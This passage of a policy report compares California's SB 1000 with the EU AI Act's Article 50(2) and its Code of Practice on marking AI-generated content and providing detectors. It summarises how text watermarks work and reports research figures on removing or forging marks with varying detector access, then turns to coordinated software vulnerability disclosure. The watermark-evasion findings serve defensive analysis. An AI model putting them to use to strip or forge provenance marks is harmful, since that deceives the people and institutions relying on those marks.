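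SB 1000 replaced the automatic revocation of licences with a series of deadlines. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the provider's system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send the licensee a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report back. If no satisfactory report arrives, the provider must tell the attorney general. But the provider has no duty to look for violations, and a developer of an open-weight model seldom knows who has downloaded it and deleted the watermarking step.

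Two exemptions remain, one for providers of video games with no user-made content and one, until 1 January 2029, for systems designed mainly as assistive technology. SB 942 had also exempted television, films and other interactive experiences with no user-made content. A program built to give synthetic voices to people who are losing their speech would qualify for the assistive technology exemption, but a general voice cloner that some patients use would not. A provider that falsely claims this exemption faces a penalty of $50,000 a day.

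The committee's June analysis lists no opponents of SB 1000, and the Senate had passed an earlier version by 33 votes to 1. TechNet, a technology industry association, offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. This is some evidence that the industry could accept a duty of this kind, or at least preferred the bill's version of the duty to the one about to take effect.

### Duties for platforms, model hosts and camera makers

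From 1 January 2027, AB 853 requires social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users to look for provenance data in the content they distribute. They must show users whether such data exists and let them inspect it, and they must not knowingly remove it. A duty on developers alone would not reach these companies, which have to put the countermeasure to use. A person scrolling through a feed would no longer have to suspect a picture, save it and find the right detector.

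But platforms only have to read data that follows a widely adopted standard, so a provider's private watermark could go unread. SB 1000 is meant to prevent this by requiring the hidden record to follow or work with recognised industry standards. SB 942 had a similar but vaguer requirement.

From the same date, websites that offer generative models for download may not knowingly host one that fails to place the hidden record. This is California's main response to open-weight models. It may keep the most blatant violators off the big hosting sites, but it does not stop a user from downloading a compliant model and disabling the marking. The penalty is also unclear, because the rule that makes each day a new violation lists providers, platforms and device makers but not hosting sites.

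Any camera, phone or voice recorder that a manufacturer first produces for sale in California on or after 1 January 2028 must, where technically feasible, record its maker and model and the time and date in each photograph or recording by default. The committee analysis describes the plan as labelling generated content "fake", labelling much real content "real", and displaying both labels online. Honest photographers have good reason to keep the labels on real content, so those may prove more durable than the labels on generated content, which forgers have good reason to delete. Newsom signed a ban on deleting digital watermarks on the same day as SB 1000, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

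### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as current technology allows, taking into account the type of content and the cost. The requirement applies regardless of the number of users. The article exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input, and certain uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.

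The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, gave providers of systems already on the market a grace period. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that this period ended on 2 December and that a provider that still doesn't mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. At $5,000 a day, California would need more than 160 years to collect that much, ignoring the exchange rate.

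Article 50(2) does not mention a detection tool. Its word "detectable" could mean that the company itself must be able to detect its output, or that the company must let everyone else do so. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues), which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, adopts the second reading. Six independent experts drafted it in consultation with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. The Code uses "encouraged" or "may" for optional measures and "will" for those a signatory needs to take to comply with the Act, which include supplying a detector.

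The European Commission says in its question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. If so, the Act already requires a detector, and companies that don't sign the Code need to either provide one or persuade a national regulator that their output is detectable in some other way. Signing doesn't conclusively prove compliance, but it makes enforcement more predictable for signatories because regulators will concentrate on whether they follow the Code. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects regulators to rely mainly on the Commission's 20 July guidelines for questions of interpretation.

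California influenced the European text. In Senator Josh Becker's press release *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026; the law took effect on August 2), the three academics who led the Code's work on marking and detection credit the Californian law with an "instrumental role" in their rules and describe the two as aligned. The two have much in common, but the Code covers the detector in far more detail.

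### What the Code requires of a detector

Providers who sign the Code mark images, video, audio and formatted documents with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because the drafters judged that no single technique was good enough. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and very short passages don't need one.

The provider must supply a detector for each marking technique it uses. It can publish a specification that others can use to build one, release a program that people run on their own computers, or operate an online service. The choice affects security because forgers can privately test fakes against a downloaded program as often as they like, whereas the operator of an online service can limit queries and look for suspicious patterns.

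Access to the detector is free, except that a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to someone who makes very heavy use of a detector that is expensive to run. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups never pay, however many files they check. The detector must be open to the general public if they may come across the content. If a system serves only the staff of an engineering firm, and safeguards keep the output inside the firm, the provider can restrict the detector to those staff.

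Plain-text watermarks are the main exception to public access because they are less reliable than image watermarks, especially in short passages. In the scheme that splits the vocabulary in half, about three in a thousand unmarked 50-word passages would draw 70% or more of their words from the favoured halves by chance. That is too many false matches for a tool that millions of people might use to accuse each other. The Code therefore lets providers reserve text detectors for verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists and educational organisations, until more reliable methods become standard.

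This restriction reduces casual accusations and makes it harder for forgers to test their edits. But a university could qualify for access when a student it accuses does not, and the student then could not repeat the test. Under the Code, anyone who runs a check can download a digitally signed record of the result, including a fingerprint of the submitted file. From this record, the student could at least confirm that the university had tested the right essay.

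The detectors that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2023 looked for statistical traces instead of marks. The Code calls this forensic detection and makes it optional, because the drafters did not consider existing methods mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements. A provider that offers it anyway may restrict it to verified experts. The drafters' caution is debatable for text, because the best commercial detectors performed well in Jabarian and Imas's tests. Providers may also choose whether to use fingerprinting or logging, which means keeping a record of what the system produced and checking submitted files against it. Forensic detection and these look-ups can still work after someone has stripped the marks, but they are all optional, so the compulsory detector is least useful against the people who try hardest to deceive.

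OpenAI was free to switch off its 2023 classifier, but a signatory to the Code can retire a detector only by replacing it with one that is at least as good and can still read the older marks. A company that stops without a replacement, for example because it is closing, must give its own detector to the regulators so that they can check old content. A duty that applied only on release day would not be enough, because a fake recording can circulate for years after the company that sold the generator has closed. The Code's rules could also keep a poor detector in service, though this risk is smaller for detectors that read marks than for statistical classifiers.

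The Code by Bontcheva and colleagues requires providers to measure error rates on varied content and to test whether the marks survive changes such as compression, screenshots, printing and scanning, or playing a recording aloud and recording it again. The last of these happens to a cloned voice on a speakerphone. Providers must also test against deliberate removal and forgery of marks. But the Code sets no maximum error rate, and providers use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

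### One detector per company

Under both laws, a provider's detection tool needs to recognise only that provider's own content. Someone who doesn't know where a suspicious recording came from would have to try one detector after another, and each attempt adds a chance of error. If 100 companies each run a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine recordings, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one detector flags a given genuine recording is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%.

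The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They can adopt a common way for software to send a file to the relevant detectors, or mark the content with a publicly readable "signpost" that shows which detector to use. They can also build a shared detector that any other signatory may join, or find another equally effective solution. With a signpost, people would run one detector instead of a hundred, which would avoid most of the accumulated errors. However, a forger could presumably try to remove the signpost along with the watermark.

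Even a perfect shared detector helps only people who think to use it. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls the European approach "Machine-Only Transparency" because a provider can comply fully while a friend who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The Code requires public access to detectors for images and sound, so Ball's complaint that most people can't reach them is overstated for those media, but the group-chat example is hard to answer. A separate paragraph of Article 50 requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to label them visibly, but fraudsters will ignore it. The Code only encourages providers to help build detectors into the platforms where people see the content, while California will soon require large platforms to display what they find.

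### How close the two laws come to a co-release duty

| | California, after SB 1000 | EU, Article 50(2) and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Producing a generative AI system that the public in California can use | Placing a generative AI system on the EU market or putting it into service |
| Content covered | Images, video and audio | Images, video, audio and text |
| Timing | Tool due as soon as the public has access | Provider tests marks and detector before the system reaches the market; older systems had until 2 December 2026 |
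| Access | Free and public, with reasonable limits against security risks and misuse | Free, and public if the public may see the content; providers may reserve text and forensic detectors for experts |
| Exemptions | Video games without user-made content; assistive technology until 2029 | Standard editing aids; systems that do not substantially alter the user's input; some law-enforcement uses |

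California's law comes close to requiring providers to release the detection tool on the same day as the system. The duty starts when the public gains access, so a provider that launches first and adds the tool a month later is in violation for that month. But nobody examines the tool beforehand, and no official has to approve the launch. The penalty is $5,000 a day, so a company in a hurry could decide to launch a month before its tool is ready and pay about $150,000.

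The Code also requires signatories to test their marks and detector before the system goes on the market, and regularly afterwards. A company that follows it must therefore have a working detector before launch. But the company does not have to show the detector to anyone outside before then, so a bank would first see it on the same day that fraudsters first see the voice cloner.

One sentence in the Code does concern earlier release. If a company supplies a generative model that others build products on, the Code encourages it to provide a detector before placing the model on the market. This is optional, and its stated purpose is to help the companies building those products comply with the law. Defenders would benefit only incidentally, if the developer also let them use the detector. Yet for an open-weight model, this may be the most important time to provide one, because fraudsters can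 start work from the model itself without waiting for anyone to build a product.

Neither California's duty nor Article 50(2) depends on how much harm a system could do, although other parts of the AI Act sort systems by risk. The same duty applies to a program that draws cartoon cats and one that imitates a customer's voice. Neither provision applies to a model that finds security flaws unless it also generates the kinds of content they cover. Officials can therefore decide which systems are covered without estimating their dangers, but the laws provide no extra lead time for the most dangerous generators.

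The lack of a head start matters most for a company's first product. If the provider keeps the same watermark, a bank has to connect its phone system to the detector only once. When the provider later releases a better voice cloner, the bank can recognise recordings made with it from the first day. Common standards would extend this advantage to new companies, whose first products could carry marks that banks and platforms can already read.

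## The detection tools released under these laws, and whether they help evaders

Most of the big image generators marked their pictures before either law required it. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used systems. They asked each one for a picture of a PhD student and for a fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, then searched the files, the documentation and any public code for a machine-readable mark. They found one in 19 systems (38%), and the share depended heavily on who ran the system:

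| Type of system | Systems with a mark |
|---|---|
| Companies using their own model in their own product | 8 of 10 |
| Products that call another company's model | 6 of 15 |
| Models and demos on the sharing site Hugging Face | 2 of 10 |
| Apps that did not say whose model they used | 3 of 15 |

Twelve of the 19 used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark (Google's Gemini used both). In six of those eight, the watermark came from a free software library used with popular open-weight models. The providers of those six had not disclosed the watermark. Many other apps built on the same models produced images without it. Only four of the 50 systems put a visible label on the fake photograph by default.

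Rijsbosch and colleagues could find an undocumented watermark only if someone had published a tool that reads it. The public has the same problem, which the 2026 laws were meant to solve.

### What the companies released in 2026

OpenAI opened an image checker to the public on 19 May 2026, before the two laws' duties began on 2 August. It looks for signed metadata and for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google DeepMind developed and OpenAI began adding to its own images at the same time. On 31 July, OpenAI extended the checker to audio and let other companies' software query it. It now also accepts PDFs. The checker recognises only OpenAI's own output. If it finds no signal, it doesn't rule out that the file came from OpenAI, because people can strip the signals.

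Text followed on 5 October. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI would add a watermark to text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, and that developers building on its models could choose to switch it on. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations", and OpenAI is giving researchers access to the detector first.

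Anthropic went further on marking but was similarly cautious about detection. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, 19 Claude models now watermark their text wherever the company offers them, although some older models do so less reliably under certain settings. Anyone can check the signed metadata in Claude's files with a free tool. The text detector is in "private preview". Regulators, journalists and other kinds of organisation that the EU Code favours can apply to use it, as can some business customers that must check their own output.

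Google has watermarked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, and it published the method and the code. Other developers can use the code to watermark and check text from their own models, but detecting Gemini's watermark requires Google's secret key. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) found in September that no public tool could test the text watermarks companies had deployed.

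| Content | Mark | Who can check for it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI images, audio and PDFs | Signed metadata, SynthID or both | Anyone |
| OpenAI text in the EU | textGrain watermark | Researchers first |
| Claude's files | Signed metadata | Anyone |
| Claude's text, worldwide | A version of SynthID-Text | Eligible organisations |
| Gemini's text | SynthID-Text | No public tool in September 2026 |

The companies have opened their detection tools for files to the public but restricted those for text, as the EU's Code of Practice allows. Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, who devised the watermark that OpenAI shelved, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.

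### How the text watermarks work

All three companies' text watermarks follow Aaronson's principle of changing only the source of the randomness used to choose each word, but OpenAI applies it differently from the other two.

SynthID-Text, which Google and Anthropic use, runs a small tournament to choose each word. It draws several candidates from the model, scores them using a secret key, and advances the higher-scoring ones. The detector recomputes the scores of the chosen words and averages them.

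A simplified tournament with one round shows why some text carries a much stronger mark. Suppose the key gives each word a score of 0 or 1 at random, and the model draws two candidates, of which the higher-scoring one wins. If the candidates are different words, at least one scores 1 three times in four, so the winner averages 0.75, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text. If they are the same word, the tournament changes nothing. When two words are equally likely, the draws differ half the time and the average is 0.625. When one of the two has a 95% probability, the draws differ about one time in ten and the average is only 0.524. Lifting a passage's total three standard deviations above chance takes about 144 words in the first case and about 4,000 in the second. More rounds strengthen the signal, but they can't mark text where the model has no real choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s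 text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "2 + 2 =", after which the watermark has nothing to act on, and explains that computer code generally carries less of the watermark for the same reason.

OpenAI's textGrain deliberately gives the key less influence than Aaronson's scheme does. In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding words completely determine the next word, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer. textGrain keeps some ordinary randomness, which makes answers more varied but weakens the mark. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) calculated how this affects detection in edited text. In their model of an n-word passage, a share n^(−p) of the words still carry the mark after editing, and the generator's uncertainty at each word (one minus the probability of the most likely word) is n^(−q). For very long passages,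 a detector can find Aaronson's mark if 2p + q < 1, but can find the basic form of textGrain only if p + q < ½.

In a 10,000-word passage where the most likely word always has a probability of 90%, the uncertainty is 10%, so q is ¼. Aaronson's mark remains detectable if more than about 3% of the words keep it, while textGrain's requires more than 10%. These percentages are only illustrative because the theory ignores constant factors. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a toy scheme that preserves as much randomness as textGrain and stays detectable in cases where textGrain fails, which suggests that OpenAI could recover some of the lost detectability with a different design.

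Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, where a token is a word or part of one. After someone changes a quarter of the words, it catches 17%. If half the passages a teacher checks are AI text edited to that extent, about 46% of the passages the detector clears are AI text.

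A mark also shows only that a model was involved. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own drafts could get those drafts marked as AI text. Two days later, Anthropic in effect replied that the mark attaches only to words Claude chooses, so light proofreading may leave too little to detect. But a translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word, so an essay that a person wrote in Polish and Claude translated into English would get the same result as one Claude wrote entirely.

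### What a public detector gives an evader

Companies usually give two reasons for keeping text detectors private. Evaders could keep altering a text until the detector finds nothing, and forgers could use the detector to put a company's mark on something its model never produced, perhaps to make a genuine document look artificial.

Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much a detector actually adds to what evaders can do without one. They had an open-weight model answer 1,000 everyday questions and watermarked the answers, which averaged about 360 tokens. The detector's false positive rate was 0.1%. They then tried to remove the mark from these answers, and to forge it on answers that people had written, with different levels of access to the detector. At the most restricted level, it returned only yes or no. At the most open, it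 returned a score for every token. These are the success rates against Aaronson's scheme with a single key:

| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no detector | Full scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rewriting the text | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by changing up to 10% of the text | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Forgery by rewriting the text | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by changing up to 10% of the text | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

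Full scores are too dangerous to publish because they make removal almost certain and make forgery, which otherwise succeeds only by chance, a realistic attack. Against a different watermarking scheme, which favours part of the vocabulary, forgery by rewriting succeeded 78.6% of the time. A single probability for the whole text is hardly safer, because repeated queries let an attacker estimate how much each word contributes. Providers can limit the number of queries, but a public tool that displays "87% likely to be AI" still reveals much more than one that displays "mark found".

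A yes-or-no detector looks far less harmful, mainly because plain rewriting already removes the mark so often. Access to one raised evaders' success rate by 11 percentage points in the table and by 4 to 11 points across the four variants that Milis and colleagues tested. It also let evaders change the text slightly less, since they could stop as soon as the mark disappeared.

The success rate understates how much a detector helps evaders who can discard failed texts. Evaders without a detector have to send all their rewritten texts, and in this test the detector would have caught about 30% of them. Evaders with a yes-or-no detector know which 19% failed, so they can send only the rest, which the same detector will not flag later. This matters little to a student who needs one essay, but it would greatly help a fraudster who can choose among hundreds of messages.

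### Publishing one of two keys

Milis and colleagues propose a way to make that advantage unreliable. The generator picks one of two secret keys at random for each word. The company publishes a detector that uses only one of the keys and keeps private a more sensitive detector that uses both. Text that passes the public detector can therefore still be flagged by the private one.

The company can also use the private key to detect tampering. On untouched text, the two keys give similar scores, and the difference between them at each word is as likely to be positive as negative. Someone who uses the public detector's scores to choose their edits changes the public score much more than the private one. To judge whether a gap is suspicious, the company randomly flips the signs of the word-by-word differences 50,000 times and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the original.

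The private key worked well against evaders who had yes-or-no access to the public detector. Evaders who could change up to 40% of the text and stopped as soon as the public detector no longer flagged it got past that detector 99% of the time, but past the company's full procedure only 10% of the time. People who made all their edits without consulting any detector got past the full procedure 75% of the time. Evaders who allowed for a stricter private test succeeded much more than 10% of the time, but less than 75%. On these figures, publishing a yes-or-no detector for half the watermark gives evaders little additional help.

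When forgers who could see the detector's full scores tried to keep the gap between the keys small, up to 44.7% of their attempts passed both private tests. The split therefore makes a yes-or-no detector safer to publish, but publishing full scores is still unsafe.

The design also leaves the public with the weaker tool. On passages of 100 tokens, the detector found 25% of the marked text with one key and 58% with both. Running two private tests raises the chance of flagging unmarked text from 0.1% to about 0.2%. If the public detector finds no mark but the company says someone has tampered with the document, a newspaper has to take the company's word. Milis and colleagues suggest licensing the full detector to platforms, investigators and plagiarism checkers, which would help the newspaper only if it also got a licence.

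Most of the team work at Meta, which signed the EU Code and so has an interest in how much access the rules require. However, their results support more openness than providers have so far allowed, and others can repeat the work because the team attacked their own watermarked copies of open-weight models. They did not attack any live product, and textGrain came out too late to include. They also tested only text, whereas the checkers already open to everyone are for images, audio and other files. Evaders alter those files in different ways, and watermarks survive differently in them, so the figures can't be applied to those checkers.

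### Why outsiders cannot check the deployed watermarks

When Anthropic announced its watermark in August, many users complained that it would make Claude's code worse, and the business press reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic said the watermark had no practical effect on quality. Within a week of the announcement, more than ten thousand people had bookmarked a program advertised as removing the watermark, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

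Nemecek and colleagues tested the complaint as well as outsiders could, by running Google's published SynthID-Text code on two open-weight models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For each of 500 open-ended prompts, they generated one answer with the watermark and two without it. The two unmarked answers differed only in their random starting point, so comparing them showed how much a model's answers vary without a watermark. The watermark changed the prose no more than a new starting point did, and another AI model showed almost no preference between the marked and unmarked answers.

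They also gave the models 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each. Gemma solved 61.8% with the watermark and 61.4% without it, a difference well within chance. Llama solved 60.7% with it and 63.8% without it, a small but real loss. Detection was a much bigger problem than quality, because a provider could watermark every program its model writes and still be unable to recognise most of them. The detector's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.55 and 0.57 for the two models on code, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 on prose. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told them apart.

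None of this establishes how well Claude's or Gemini's watermark performs, because small changes in the set-up have large effects. In Milis and colleagues' tests, the same two-key watermark was detectable in 96% of 100-token passages from one small open-weight model but only 6% from another, whose word choices were more predictable. A company may also switch the watermark off wherever the next word is highly predictable, which would protect the quality of code but make the watermark harder to detect. Nemecek and colleagues found that no company had disclosed whether it does this, or how much of its output goes unmarked as a result.

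Privacy is even harder to check. Anthropic says that nobody can trace its watermark to a person or organisation. The published method carries no identifying information, but a company could give each customer a separate key and then trace a text to a customer by checking which key matched. Outsiders could not tell from the text, so only an audit of how the company manages its keys could show whether it does this.

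Nemecek and colleagues want providers to release paired outputs with and without the mark, disclose their settings, and supply a detector that returns a score. They also call for accredited auditors, a common test procedure and detectors that work across companies. The demand for scores conflicts with Milis and colleagues' finding that scores are what attackers need most. Nemecek and colleagues also consider limiting scores to accredited testers, which would largely resolve the conflict. Everyone could get the detector's yes-or-no answer, and the testers could use the scores to measure how often it is wrong.

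Anthropic's detector was still only planned when Nemecek and colleagues wrote. Independent researchers can now apply to use it, so they may be able to measure how often it flags human writing that Claude has lightly edited. They would still need unmarked output from the same models to test how marking affects quality.

### What changed at the providers, and what nobody measured

The EU law's clearest effect has been on text. OpenAI, which had withheld its earlier text watermark, introduced textGrain to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic gives the same reason for marking Claude's text. About 190 organisations signed the Code, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) describes text watermarks and signed metadata spreading across the major providers once the duty began. Google had already started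 voluntarily, but its largest rivals did not follow until the law required it.

The law also affects people outside Europe, partly by accident. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region, while OpenAI marks ChatGPT text only in the EU. An American customer who dislikes Claude's watermark can therefore switch to ChatGPT, the kind of commercial loss that had worried OpenAI.

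For images, the laws' effect is harder to isolate. Eight of the ten companies in Rijsbosch and colleagues' survey that used their own models already marked their images, so marking by such companies in late 2026 is weak evidence that the laws had an effect. The public checkers are a clearer change, although OpenAI launched its image checker before the duties began. Only 11 of the other 40 systems marked their images, so the laws could change much more among smaller apps. Rijsbosch and colleagues published their inspection software, so repeating the survey would take little work and would show whether those apps now comply.

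Platforms can use third-party text detectors without waiting for providers to open their own. Axios reported that the newsletter service Substack had added Pangram, the commercial detector that did well in Jabarian and Imas's tests. Pangram doesn't need a provider's key, so it can check text from many companies' models.

Rijsbosch and colleagues counted marks, Milis and colleagues counted successful attacks, and Nemecek and colleagues measured quality and detection. None of them measured whether the marks or the checkers reduced fraud or deception. A bank could start by collecting recordings of calls it later confirmed as cloned-voice fraud and counting how many carried a mark that a public tool could read. If hardly any did, either fraudsters were using programs that don't mark their output or the marks were lost before the bank recorded the call, and a more accurate detector for marked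 audio would do little to protect the bank's customers.

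## Coordinated disclosure of software vulnerabilities

Software security has paired dangers with remedies for decades, and economists have measured some of the results. The danger is knowledge of a flaw that lets an attacker into a program, and the remedy is a patch. Under coordinated disclosure, the people who can write the patch learn of the flaw before the public does.

### From discovery to installation

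Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially made picture can take over any phone with a certain graphics chip. The researcher could sell the discovery to a broker who supplies governments, and the chip's maker might never hear of it. Instead, the researcher writes privately to the maker (the "vendor") and explains how to reproduce the attack.

If the vendor doesn't answer, the researcher can turn to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between researchers and vendors. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that the center's staff check the report, try to reach the vendor, and plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt, so a vendor can't delay publication by not responding.

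If the vendor does answer, both sides keep the flaw secret while the vendor writes a patch. This embargo fails if someone leaks the details or an attacker finds the same flaw independently. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, refuses by default to share its reports with other affected organisations. In its policy FAQ, Project Zero (2019) blames such sharing for leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Defender-first access could have the same problems, since it also depends on a selected group keeping something dangerous to itself.

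After a chip maker finishes a patch, phone manufacturers must build it into their own updates, and any of them can be slow. Willis (2025), announcing a change in Project Zero's policy, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". Open-source projects have a similar problem, because anyone can read a fix in the public code before users receive it. Schoen (2022) measured this delay for 75 flaws in web browsers and browser engines. On average, the fix appeared in the public code after 8.8 days and reached users 37.3 days later.

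The researcher then publishes the technical details, and the flaw gets an entry in CVE, a shared public catalogue. Customers can now judge how urgent the update is, and attackers can read the same description. Finally, the phone's owner has to install the update. The flaw remains on phones whose owners postpone the update and on phones too old to receive it.

### The deadlines

CERT/CC used to wait for the vendor's patch before it published a vulnerability. In October 2000, it announced that it would publish after 45 days whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusual cases (CERT/CC, 2000). Critics thought even that was too slow. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days".

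For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, according to Project Zero's FAQ, and some never arrived. The team therefore adopted a 90-day deadline. By July 2025 it had extended the deadline in only 10 of about 2,100 cases, including the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors, which got 216 days.

From 2021, if a vendor met the deadline, Project Zero also withheld the details for another 30 days to give users time to install the patch. It abolished this extra time on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that attackers with AI models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the delay only gave users a false sense of secrecy. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over each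 one.

The table shows when details become public, in days after the first report, for a vendor that patches in 47 days, one that patches in 83 and one that never patches. It leaves out grace periods and other exceptions.

| Policy | Patch on day 47 | Patch on day 83 | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 77 | 113 | 90 |
| Project Zero, now | 90 | 90 | 90 |
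| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The current rule rewards speed more than the old one did. A vendor that patches on day 47 gives its users 43 days to install the update before the details come out, while one that patches on day 83 gives them a week. In 2028, the details would appear before either patch. Of the eight vendors Schoen lists by name, only Linux fixed its flaws in under 30 days on average between 2019 and 2021.

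Vendors told Project Zero that an abrupt change could expose users to unfixed flaws. They also feared having to fix flaws the team reported before more serious ones reported by others, and warned that a vendor might stop trying to meet an impossible deadline. Silvanovich gives these concerns as the reason for tightening the rule in stages.

### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a vendor that pays for a patch while its customers suffer most of the losses from attacks. Suppose that finishing a patch in t days costs the vendor $900,000/t, because faster work is more expensive, and that customers lose $1,000 for every day they wait. The total cost is lowest at 30 days, when each side bears $30,000. But a vendor that bears only a ninth of its customers' losses will minimise 900,000/t + 1,000t/9, so it will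 take 90 days and raise the total cost from $60,000 to $100,000. A disclosure deadline makes delay more expensive for the vendor, because customers will blame it for attacks that follow publication. In the model, the best policy is neither permanent secrecy nor instant disclosure, which would leave the vendor no time to write a patch.

Most of the evidence suggests that the threat of disclosure makes vendors patch faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Telang, Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang, estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release its patch at any given moment. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted the same team's data from 2001 to 2003, and there publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer. But the plot doesn't adjust for severity. If researchers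 tend to keep the worst flaws private and vendors fix the worst flaws first, privately reported flaws can be patched sooner even if disclosure speeds up patching. The 2010 estimate does adjust for severity, so it deserves more weight, though it can't rule out other differences between the two groups of flaws.

According to Project Zero's own figures, 1,927 of its reports were subject to its 90-day deadline between February 2015, when it introduced a 14-day grace period, and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. Average fix times fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days in 2021.

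There is no comparison group, however, and Schoen concedes that vendors may handle Project Zero's reports faster than others, both because the team will publish and because its reports are reliable. Vendors may therefore achieve some of this speed by delaying fixes for flaws that less famous researchers reported. The contrast with the decade before the deadline is still hard to dismiss, since the same company's researchers were already reporting flaws then.

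### Does publication bring more attacks?

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied attackers' behaviour using 14 honeypots. These are computers with no legitimate users, so attacks on them are easy to recognise. The researchers recorded the honeypots' traffic in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, and searched it for attempts to exploit 328 flaws. Some of these flaws were still secret when the traffic was recorded, and the researchers identified the attacks on them afterwards.

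One study compared how attacks changed over time on secret, published and patched flaws. Publishing a flaw without a patch added about 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Patching a flaw that was already public removed about 0.48. When the vendor published and patched a secret flaw together, attacks rose by about 0.25, but the standard error was 0.20, so the increase could be due to chance. The first attack came after 16 days on average when there was a patch and after 40 when there wasn't, presumably because attackers could use the patch to find the flaw.

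These estimates are fragile. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, and one result reverses in another of the paper's models, where patched flaws drew slightly more attacks than published flaws without a patch. Honeypots also miss attackers who target a particular victim.

Mitra and Ransbotham had more success with a narrower question in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015). They compared flaws that researchers had fully disclosed with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure brought attacks earlier and spread them across more targets, but did not change their total number. The effect was larger when many flaws were disclosed at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of periods when defenders are busy. AI tools now find flaws in bulk, which keeps defenders constantly busy.

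### How soon attackers follow

Of the recent figures, those from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, come closest to measuring the time from patch to attack. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the average for 2025 at −7 days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The average can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploit one flaw 100 days before its patch and nine others 10 days after theirs, the average is −1 day.

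Other companies count from the day a flaw's details become public, which is often but not always the day of the patch, and their results disagree:

- Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, takes that figure from the security company Rapid7's report on the third quarter of 2026.
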